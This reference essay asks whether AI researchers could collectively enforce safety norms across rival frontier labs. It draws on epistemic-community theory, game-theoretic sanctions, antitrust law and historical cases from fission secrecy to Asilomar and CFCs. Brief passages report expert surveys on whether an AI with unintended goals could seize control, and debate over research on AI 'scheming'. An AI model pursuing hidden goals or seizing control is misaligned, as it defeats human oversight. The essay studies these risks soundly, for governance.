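# AI researchers as a community that enforces safety norms across rival firms

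## Epistemic communities and the problem of restraint among rival firms

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, which takes time. Suppose one lab has a model ready, a rival will release its own within weeks, and the lab's managers decide to skip part of the testing. The researchers who would have run those tests object. The managers reply that waiting would achieve nothing because the rival will not wait, and they may well be right about the rival.

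The researchers have no authority over the release, but they have skills that the lab cannot easily replace and former colleagues at the rival who may agree with them. If researchers at both companies expect the same tests, and would penalise either company for dropping them, together they uphold a safety norm (a shared expectation about what an AI developer should or should not do) that neither company would keep alone. Two older bodies of theory help to judge whether that is realistic. Work in international relations examines how experts influence governments, and work in economics examines what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse.

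### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain how governments come to cooperate on problems that their leaders do not understand. Part of his answer was the epistemic community, which he defined as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

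- values, which give them a reason to act in public affairs at all;
- causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the main problems in their field, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results;
- tests of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge in the field;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices aimed at particular problems, presumably because they think human welfare will gain from it.

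Most groups of experts have only some of these features. Economists, for example, share methods and a body of accepted knowledge but not policy goals, so Haas counts them as a profession rather than an epistemic community, though a subgroup such as the Keynesians could qualify. Members of interest groups and social movements share goals but need not agree about causes. Haas's test is how a group responds when evidence undermines its causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group carries on. In the international dispute over whaling, he classes the cetologists (scientists who study whales) as an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an interest group, and the environmentalists as a lobbying coalition built around the issue.

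The withdrawal test is hard, and people who have staked their reputations on a warning may fail it. Haas also studies whether experts have influence and leaves open whether they are right, so a community can meet all four criteria and still enforce a norm that protects nobody.

### How experts gain influence

Haas's account starts from uncertainty. A government facing an unfamiliar technical problem lacks both data and an understanding of how the process works and what would follow from each choice. Experts can supply that understanding, but leaders do not always notice that they need it. Out of habit, they often do not seek help until there is a crisis, although sometimes the experts' own findings alarm them into seeking it.

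Once leaders ask for advice, experts can influence them by explaining causes and likely results, tracing how one problem affects others, helping a government work out its interests, and helping to write the policy. They also limit politicians' choices by ruling options out. Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes call in experts to justify a decision they have already made and to share the blame if it fails, but he thinks these experts may still get their own way.

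An epistemic community's influence lasts longest when its members take jobs in ministries, regulatory bodies and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem becomes routine there. Cooperation that begins this way can persist after the balance of power that first allowed it has changed.

All of this concerns states, but there is some case for extending it to companies. A lab's success, like a state's, depends on its rivals' choices, its managers cannot estimate all the consequences of what they build, and the experts already work inside the institution. In a sentence about the ozone dispute, Haas mentions corporate scientists who stood by their findings even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

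But the theory has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on the concept had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases, which is a poor basis for predicting when such communities succeed. Haas himself accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can do. One failure he cites is especially relevant here because it shows that agreement among experts leads to restraint only if they agree that restraint is needed. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, new knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

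### Exit and voice

Haas's routes all work by persuasion, which may not be enough in the case of the skipped test. The managers can accept everything the researchers tell them about the danger and still release the model because of competition from the rival. The researchers then need a way to penalize whoever breaks the norm. Haas does discuss sanctions, drawing on the sociologist Joseph Ben-David's observation that scientific communities keep their members in line with very few informal ones. But these sanctions apply to colleagues, and they affect an employer only if they change what its staff do.

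In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a deteriorating organisation. Exit means leaving, as when an employee quits or a customer buys elsewhere. Voice means staying and pressing for change from within. Hirschman later wrote that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice except where loyalty is present, and voice as typically demanding time, effort and sometimes money. His view of exit fits a researcher with an offer from another lab well, but for one who joined because she believed in the lab's mission, leaving may be a greater sacrifice than pressing for change.

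The two responses can interfere with each other. Hirschman (1994) described voice as "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members leave. In a lab, the people who care most about testing are likely to be the first to resign over a skipped test, which leaves fewer objectors at the next dispute. If they join the rival, they take their skill with them, which helps the norm only if the rival follows it. But managers have more reason to listen to an objector who could leave at any time. Exit may therefore help the norm most as a credible threat that researchers rarely have to carry out.

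### Why a lab struggles to hold back alone

A simple game illustrates the problem the researchers face. Two labs each choose whether to hold back (keep the safeguard and accept the delay) or to race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

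If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Lab B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs' position in 2026. Events in 2023 fit the pattern. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust specialist Nicholas Felstead (2026) recounts how the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training for six months and collected tens of thousands of signatures. No lab paused, and Felstead thinks this was plainly because none could be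 confident that the others would follow.

These payoffs may be wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. If he is right, the 4 for racing alone is too high, and market pressure already restrains the labs. That seems plausible for faults that customers can see, but much less so for catastrophic risks, which, as Felstead points out, fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

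Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Taken literally, this means that it prefers to hold back when its rival does, which contradicts the table. Two labs with that preference would face an easier problem, one of trust, because each would keep the safeguard once it was sure the other would. Even so, neither would want to move first. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front.

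### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

American antitrust law makes companies wary of the obvious remedy, a contract in which both labs promise to hold back and let each other check. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds without examining the justification, and Felstead notes that a promise to limit output is the standard example. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop and release products. Safety may not be a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A lab that signs risks years of litigation, treble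 damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

Making a pause more credible also increases its legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a lab stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other labs, once notified, stop work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal danger if each lab decides for itself, but then no lab is bound to pause. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, though one lab's failed test still halts another lab's work. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, because the notification duties, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause credible are also evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

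Not all lawyers think the antitrust risk is this great. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe favour competition and that existing doctrine protects them, according to Clubic. After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

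Much of this disagreement disappears once sharing information is distinguished from coordinating the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which federal enforcers accepted the sharing of technical data about cyber threats. Labs could probably share findings about dangerous model behaviour on a similar basis. The statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a slowdown requires. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such deals, likewise finds that existing statutes offer only partial protection.

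Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the mere potential for antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded. Nine days after Amodei published his essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate it. A statute requiring every lab to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the antitrust risk, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's appeal.

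### What a sanction from researchers changes

Researchers can act without any contract between their employers, although bargaining through a union falls under separate antitrust rules. Suppose a lab can expect its researchers to reduce its payoff by C if it races. If its rival holds back, the lab gets 4 − C by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the lab gets 2 − C by racing and 1 by holding back. When C exceeds 1, the lab does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust or inspect its rival.

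The expected sanction depends on three quantities:

C = p × s × L

Here p is the chance that the breach becomes known, s is the share of researchers who act on it (by resigning, refusing the work or criticising the lab in public), and L is the loss to the lab if all its researchers act. If p = 0.8, s = 0.25 and L = 8, then C = 0.8 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.6. Racing is now worth 2.4 against a rival that holds back and 0.4 against one that races, compared with 3 and 1 for holding back. If both labs face this sanction, both hold back and get 3 each. The researchers never have to carry out the threat, and both labs do better than when they were free to race.

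The payoffs and the formula are this reference's own illustration and are not based on measurements, but they show how easily the result can fail. With p and L as above, the result requires about 16 per cent of the researchers to be willing to act. If the lab becomes secretive enough to halve the chance of discovery, C drops to 0.8 and racing is again the lab's better option. The same happens if the lab learns to do without half of what its researchers contribute, so that L falls to 4.

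Multiplying s by L also assumes that every researcher counts equally, which is surely wrong, since losing a few people who understand a critical system could hurt a lab more than losing a hundred recent hires. The value of s also depends on researchers' incentives. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, one more person who acts raises the expected sanction by 0.0064, while that person may lose their salary. Each researcher would therefore prefer that others act, which is the same dilemma the labs face. Haas expects common beliefs, including the shared values in his definition, to offset or outweigh the pull of individual careers. Without something of the kind, s would stay close to zero.

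A lab that doesn't care about the community's opinion escapes the sanction. It may recruit people who do not share the norm, or have little need for a good reputation among researchers. For such a lab, L is close to zero and racing remains the better choice. If Lab A faces the sanction of 1.6 and Lab B faces none, Lab A holds back and gets 1, while Lab B races and gets 4. Without any sanction, each would get 2. Anthropic's June essay, which Felstead quotes, warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe", and researchers who can discipline only the more careful lab would bring about that outcome.

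## Earlier cases of scientists restraining research or industry

The sanction in that example is invented, but scientists have tried to impose real ones. In 1939 a group of physicists tried to stop colleagues from publishing results on nuclear fission. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments, and atmospheric scientists began pressing governments and chemical companies to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each group eventually got much of what it wanted, but enforcement soon passed to someone with more power over offenders.

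### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted money because he had taken out a patent.

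Szilard tried again on 2 February 1939, in a letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team. He wrote that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and that he would cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

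Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that each author had a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted the plan could work but went along with it.

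Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and on 7 April he cabled that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to publish first so that he could raise money for industrial nuclear power. As far as his team knew, the pact came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep it. They had also seen an American press report suggesting, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. Only physicists at Columbia were doing a similar experiment, and they were waiting for the French team's answer, but the French thought laboratories everywhere were racing them.

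In the formula C = p × s × L, the chance of discovery was high because publishing was itself the breach. The weak term was the loss to the offender. Szilard thought the Americans could penalize the French by continuing to withhold, since they could read French results while the French could not read theirs. Fermi was not convinced, and a scientist who published first would still get the credit. After Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results, the Columbia group published too.

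A second French paper, published on 22 April, gave an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. Several in Germany wrote to their government, and one in Britain warned the British government. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries.

### How journal editors made the secrecy work

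Wartime secrecy covered physics research in Europe from September 1939, but American physicists kept publishing. As late as April 1940, an admiral told Szilard that scientists could censor themselves if they wished, but the government would do nothing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a doctoral student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He recognised that this was a greater sacrifice for people without a reputation, and suggested paying young physicists to make up for it.

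One result withheld that spring probably mattered a great deal. Fermi and the student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it usable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

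Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published work that was an essential step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. He proposed that they send every paper on fission to his group, which would hold back the sensitive ones and eventually publish them with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the physicists controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

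Breit needed the cooperation of only a small number of editors, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to keep its word. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through a single office, so a physicist who disagreed with the policy no longer had anywhere obvious to publish. Those who complied kept their claim to priority. The fall of France also made physicists much more willing to accept the plan. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

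While Szilard was campaigning for secrecy, he and Albert Einstein were also pressing the American government to support fission research. The physicists' norm was meant to keep knowledge from hostile governments, and it allowed their own side to develop the technology as fast as it could. The episode is therefore good evidence that researchers can control publication, but rather poor evidence that they can agree not to build something.

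### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University gathered a few colleagues at the request of the National Academy of Sciences, and they decided to ask the whole field to stop certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they singled out experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Their letter, *Potential biohazards of recombinant DNA molecules* (1974), ran in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings*.

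Many scientists protested, but everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. (The physicists of 1939 had asked each other to stop publishing, not to stop experimenting.)

Berg had advantages that Szilard lacked. Berg and Baltimore's nine co-signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The letter cited the signatories' own published and unpublished experiments. Rival scientists could see that the people asking for a pause were giving up their own lead, whereas Joliot-Curie had good reason to fear that waiting would give Columbia the lead. The request was also narrow, and the pause would end once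 an international meeting had assessed the hazards.

The letter set no penalty. A biologist could presumably have done a forbidden experiment in private, but would have gained little from it, because publishing the result would have revealed the breach. A biologist who was found out would likely have been disgraced among the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications. That would have deterred an academic much more than a company, which can profit from a result without publishing it.

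The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Time reported that 134 scientists attended, while the National Library of Medicine puts the number at 150. Lawyers attended too and, according to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, so did journalists and policymakers. After a "contentious and grueling" few days, the participants replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need stricter laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous work.

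In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on the same pattern. It made following them a condition of its grants, so a university that ignored them could lose its funding. Local committees had to review experiments in advance. But the NIH could only ask companies that paid for their own research to comply.

### The complaint that scientists decided alone

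Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that the scientists behind the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were making public policy in private. Later critics focused on the conference's agenda, which left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings and dealt mainly with how to keep altered microbes inside a laboratory. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that this reduced a broad question about the uses of a technology to a technical one that biologists could settle among themselves. Such a norm may make experiments safer, but it gives the public no say in whether the research should happen or for what purpose.

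The organisers can reasonably argue that scientists who could barely agree on laboratory precautions in a few days would almost certainly not have agreed on weapons or human heredity, and that without an agreement there would have been no precautions. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as little sign emerged of the accidents people had feared. The biologists therefore seem to have been careful enough about laboratory safety.

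Outsiders would not necessarily have overseen recombinant DNA research worse than scientists did. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to study them. The board heard from both sides for months, then recommended that the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. Involving the public slowed the decision but did not lead to a ban, and it gave residents a say in a risk they would bear.

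### Chlorofluorocarbons and the conversion of DuPont

Physicists and biologists were restraining colleagues, but the scientists who worried about CFCs had to restrain an industry, and they could not do that by withholding papers or grants.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), based on more than 35 interviews, describes the people who took up this finding as an epistemic community, a type of expert network he defined in the same journal issue. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* charts the members he identified, including Molina and Rowland, atmospheric scientists at Harvard, NASA and institutes in Germany and Britain, and State Department officials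 such as Richard Benedick. They wanted governments and manufacturers to cut CFCs. Haas argues that they influenced the timing and strictness of the rules, partly by persuading individuals and partly by gaining control of decision-making channels. They had the most effect through the United States government and DuPont, the largest producer, because changes in those two altered the situation for every other government and company.

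DuPont's conduct gives this account some support. In the mid-1970s the company promised to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It later hired an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland. In June 1986 McFarland and a colleague began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing production would significantly deplete ozone. Management accepted their advice, and in September DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later, 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production. In March 1988 an expert panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs altogether. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during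 those days.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, the source of much of this chronology, think there was little left to discuss because DuPont had made its choice in 1986, when it saw that a treaty could create a market for substitutes. CFCs had been a poor business since the 1970s, when American consumers and regulators turned against their use in spray cans and left producers with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. DuPont's spending is consistent with this view. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company revived its research on substitutes in 1986, before the treaty, and committed over $30 million to it in 1988 and over $45 million in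 1989.

DuPont's public statements also suggest that scientists did not simply persuade the company. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that there was no imminent crisis. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the Senate that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* records.

But the profit explanation also depends on the scientists. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and regulation looked unlikely. Substitutes offered no profit until regulation seemed likely again, after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Profit probably explains why DuPont stopped resisting regulation and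 even helped, but not why it faced regulation at all. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

Scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole during the treaty negotiations, and the strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible came just after governments signed. These dates support at least part of the argument in AEI's *More Problems with the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, which rejects the familiar account in which research moved steadily towards a consensus that then produced the policy.

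The public played a larger part in restricting CFCs than it did at Asilomar. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed before the federal government acted. David Toke has criticized Haas for giving experts too much influence and interest groups and social movements too little. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, replies that part of this criticism misreads the theory. Toke still seems to be right about spray cans, because DuPont lost money when customers boycotted them for the reason scientists had supplied.

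The American spray-can ban lost DuPont and other domestic producers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European companies went on selling. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, described the European Community as the main opponent of controls. DuPont supported the treaty only on the understanding that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Governments could offer that assurance because they could measure production and restrict trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Producers could therefore no longer escape the rule by ignoring what scientists thought.

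Some of the longest resistance came from other experts. The historian Abeer Saha (2025) studied the American society of heating, refrigeration and air-conditioning engineers, whose members were well placed to develop safer alternatives. For more than a decade, these engineers cast doubt on the science and treated concern about CFCs as an attack on engineering and on American technological dominance, and they continued even after DuPont had accepted controls.

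## Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community

Technical skill alone does not show that AI researchers would defend a safety norm together, since the refrigeration engineers who fought controls on CFCs were also experts. Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community may also differ between three groups. Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work at frontier labs, others at universities or at non-profits such as METR, which tests the labs' models. Frontier-lab researchers include the labs' safety staff and their colleagues who make models more capable. The wider machine-learning field includes academics and engineers, many of whom never work on a frontier model.

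Even safety research has unclear boundaries. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers talk about their work. For instance, a study of biased hiring software would meet it, but most researchers would call the study AI ethics.

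### Shared values

Safety researchers come closest to having the common values that Haas requires. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". Its members drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future should strongly influence what people do now) and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

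Ahmed's team, which began the work at Princeton, analysed four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists them as career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the community's ideas on a forum, take its career advice, and join an AI company while still reading safety papers on the same forum. On Ahmed's account, moral convictions and claims to knowledge merge in this process. Someone convinced that preventing extinction matters most will study and forecast extinction risks, and the results reach companies and governments as technical advice.

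This kind of analysis can show how ideas spread, but not how many researchers hold them. Ahmed and her colleagues also use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, to mean a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, so a group could meet their definition without agreeing about causes. Some members may not even share the values. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled meeting people wearing effective-altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

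AI ethics researchers also want to protect people from AI, but they concentrate on harm that is already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

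The 83.1 per cent figure probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The in-group share was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, and these shares produce exactly 83.1 per cent overall if every author counts as one or the other. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one group.

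Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, but a few prolific authors connect everyone in this network, whatever their subject. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the figure was 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. In their abstract they write that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections, but their results give the figure for authors. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

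Some ethics researchers think work on extinction risk diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. They therefore have little reason to penalise a lab for skipping a test for catastrophic abilities, even if they distrust the lab as much as safety researchers do.

### Causal beliefs

Safety researchers agree less about causes than their shared values might suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by the non-profit FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. The table shows how many took each side in the main disputes.

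| Belief | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 |
| AI that automates AI research will cause a very rapid jump in abilities | 4 | 1 |
| An AI with goals its operators did not intend could seize control | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation of AI development is an important safeguard | 7 | 2 |
| Developers should slow down or pause | 3 | 1 |

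The remaining interviewees did not necessarily disagree, because not every interview covered every topic. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which probably increased the disagreement. But everyone interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, was available. The interviews ended in February 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, so some of these opinions have surely changed.

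The disagreements affect which norms researchers would defend. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, thought language models were good at working out what people want, and that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Someone with this view would worry less about a model's hidden goals than about whether it would help an attacker. Nora Belrose put the probability of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more that AI would concentrate wealth and power.

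In early 2024, a norm against skipping tests had wider support than one about the speed of development. Eight interviewees emphasised technical solutions, and five of them wanted thorough safety tests for frontier models. Among those who favoured regulation, the most common proposal was to require tests before release.

Evidence about the wider field is thinner. McLean cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which 2,704 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This suggests that concern extends well beyond safety specialists, but researchers who give the same figure may disagree about what would cause the disaster and whether the risk is worth taking. Other scholars dispute the assumptions behind claims of existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed those assumptions in *AI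 going rogue?* (2025) and concluded that researchers should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI becomes embedded in society.

### Tests of validity and a common policy

A community can meet Haas's definition even if outsiders don't accept its tests of validity. Safety researchers have built their own system for judging claims, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Many publish first on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, because review at even the fastest conferences takes about three months. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once existing members trust them, and a job in the field is not enough.

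This system is fast, but a small group of reviewers can easily share the same mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. They fear that a close-knit group already worried about AI will read too much into what models do, as the ape researchers did with their animals.

Commercial interests also affect what researchers can check. A former OpenAI employee said that a large staff of policy, communications and legal workers searched papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If a lab withholds a finding about a dangerous model, researchers at rival labs cannot judge the finding, even if they all share the same standards.

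Haas uses "common policy enterprise" to mean a continuing set of practices. Researchers from competing labs wrote a joint paper in 2025 on keeping AI reasoning readable, and the signatories of the July 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement supported a common position on the speed of development. But people can sign a statement without changing how they work.

### Who could impose a sanction

Safety researchers are therefore the only one of the three groups that comes close to Haas's definition, and they agree more on values than on causes. Cross treats epistemic communities as varying in strength and expects the more cohesive ones to have more influence. On that view, safety researchers are a moderately strong community, but they probably cannot impose the sanction alone.

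In the earlier example, the chance of discovery was 0.8, the lab's loss if everyone acted was 8, and the expected sanction had to exceed 1. Suppose the lab employs 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on safety. If only those 50 resign, the expected sanction is 0.8 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.32. To push it above 1, more than 100 other researchers would have to act as well. Even 0.32 may be too high an estimate, because managers who want to skip a test will hardly mind losing the people who run it, unless customers, regulators or potential recruits treat the departures as a warning.

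Those other researchers do not have to share every belief of the safety staff. Haas found that in disputes over Mediterranean pollution, groups of natural scientists allied themselves with an ecological epistemic community although they held only some of its beliefs. A researcher who doubts that AI will ever seize control may still refuse to help release an untested model. Frontier-lab researchers could thus punish a breach of a norm without being an epistemic community, if enough of them accept that norm. They would depend on safety researchers for the evidence that the breach is dangerous.

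The wider field has less power over a lab. In 1940 physicists could stop publication on fission because a few editors controlled the journals. Machine-learning researchers post their papers online, where no editor can block them, and labs keep much of their important work private. Professors can discourage students from joining a lab that breaks a norm, but the loss of recruits would take years to affect the lab.

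### Researchers in China, at Meta and xAI, and in open-weight development

A sanction that affects only the more careful labs can leave everyone worse off, so it matters whether researchers at other labs would take part. According to Haas, national epistemic communities can become transnational as ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. He sees strong evidence of a transnational community when people in different countries work together on a common policy without any shared material interest.

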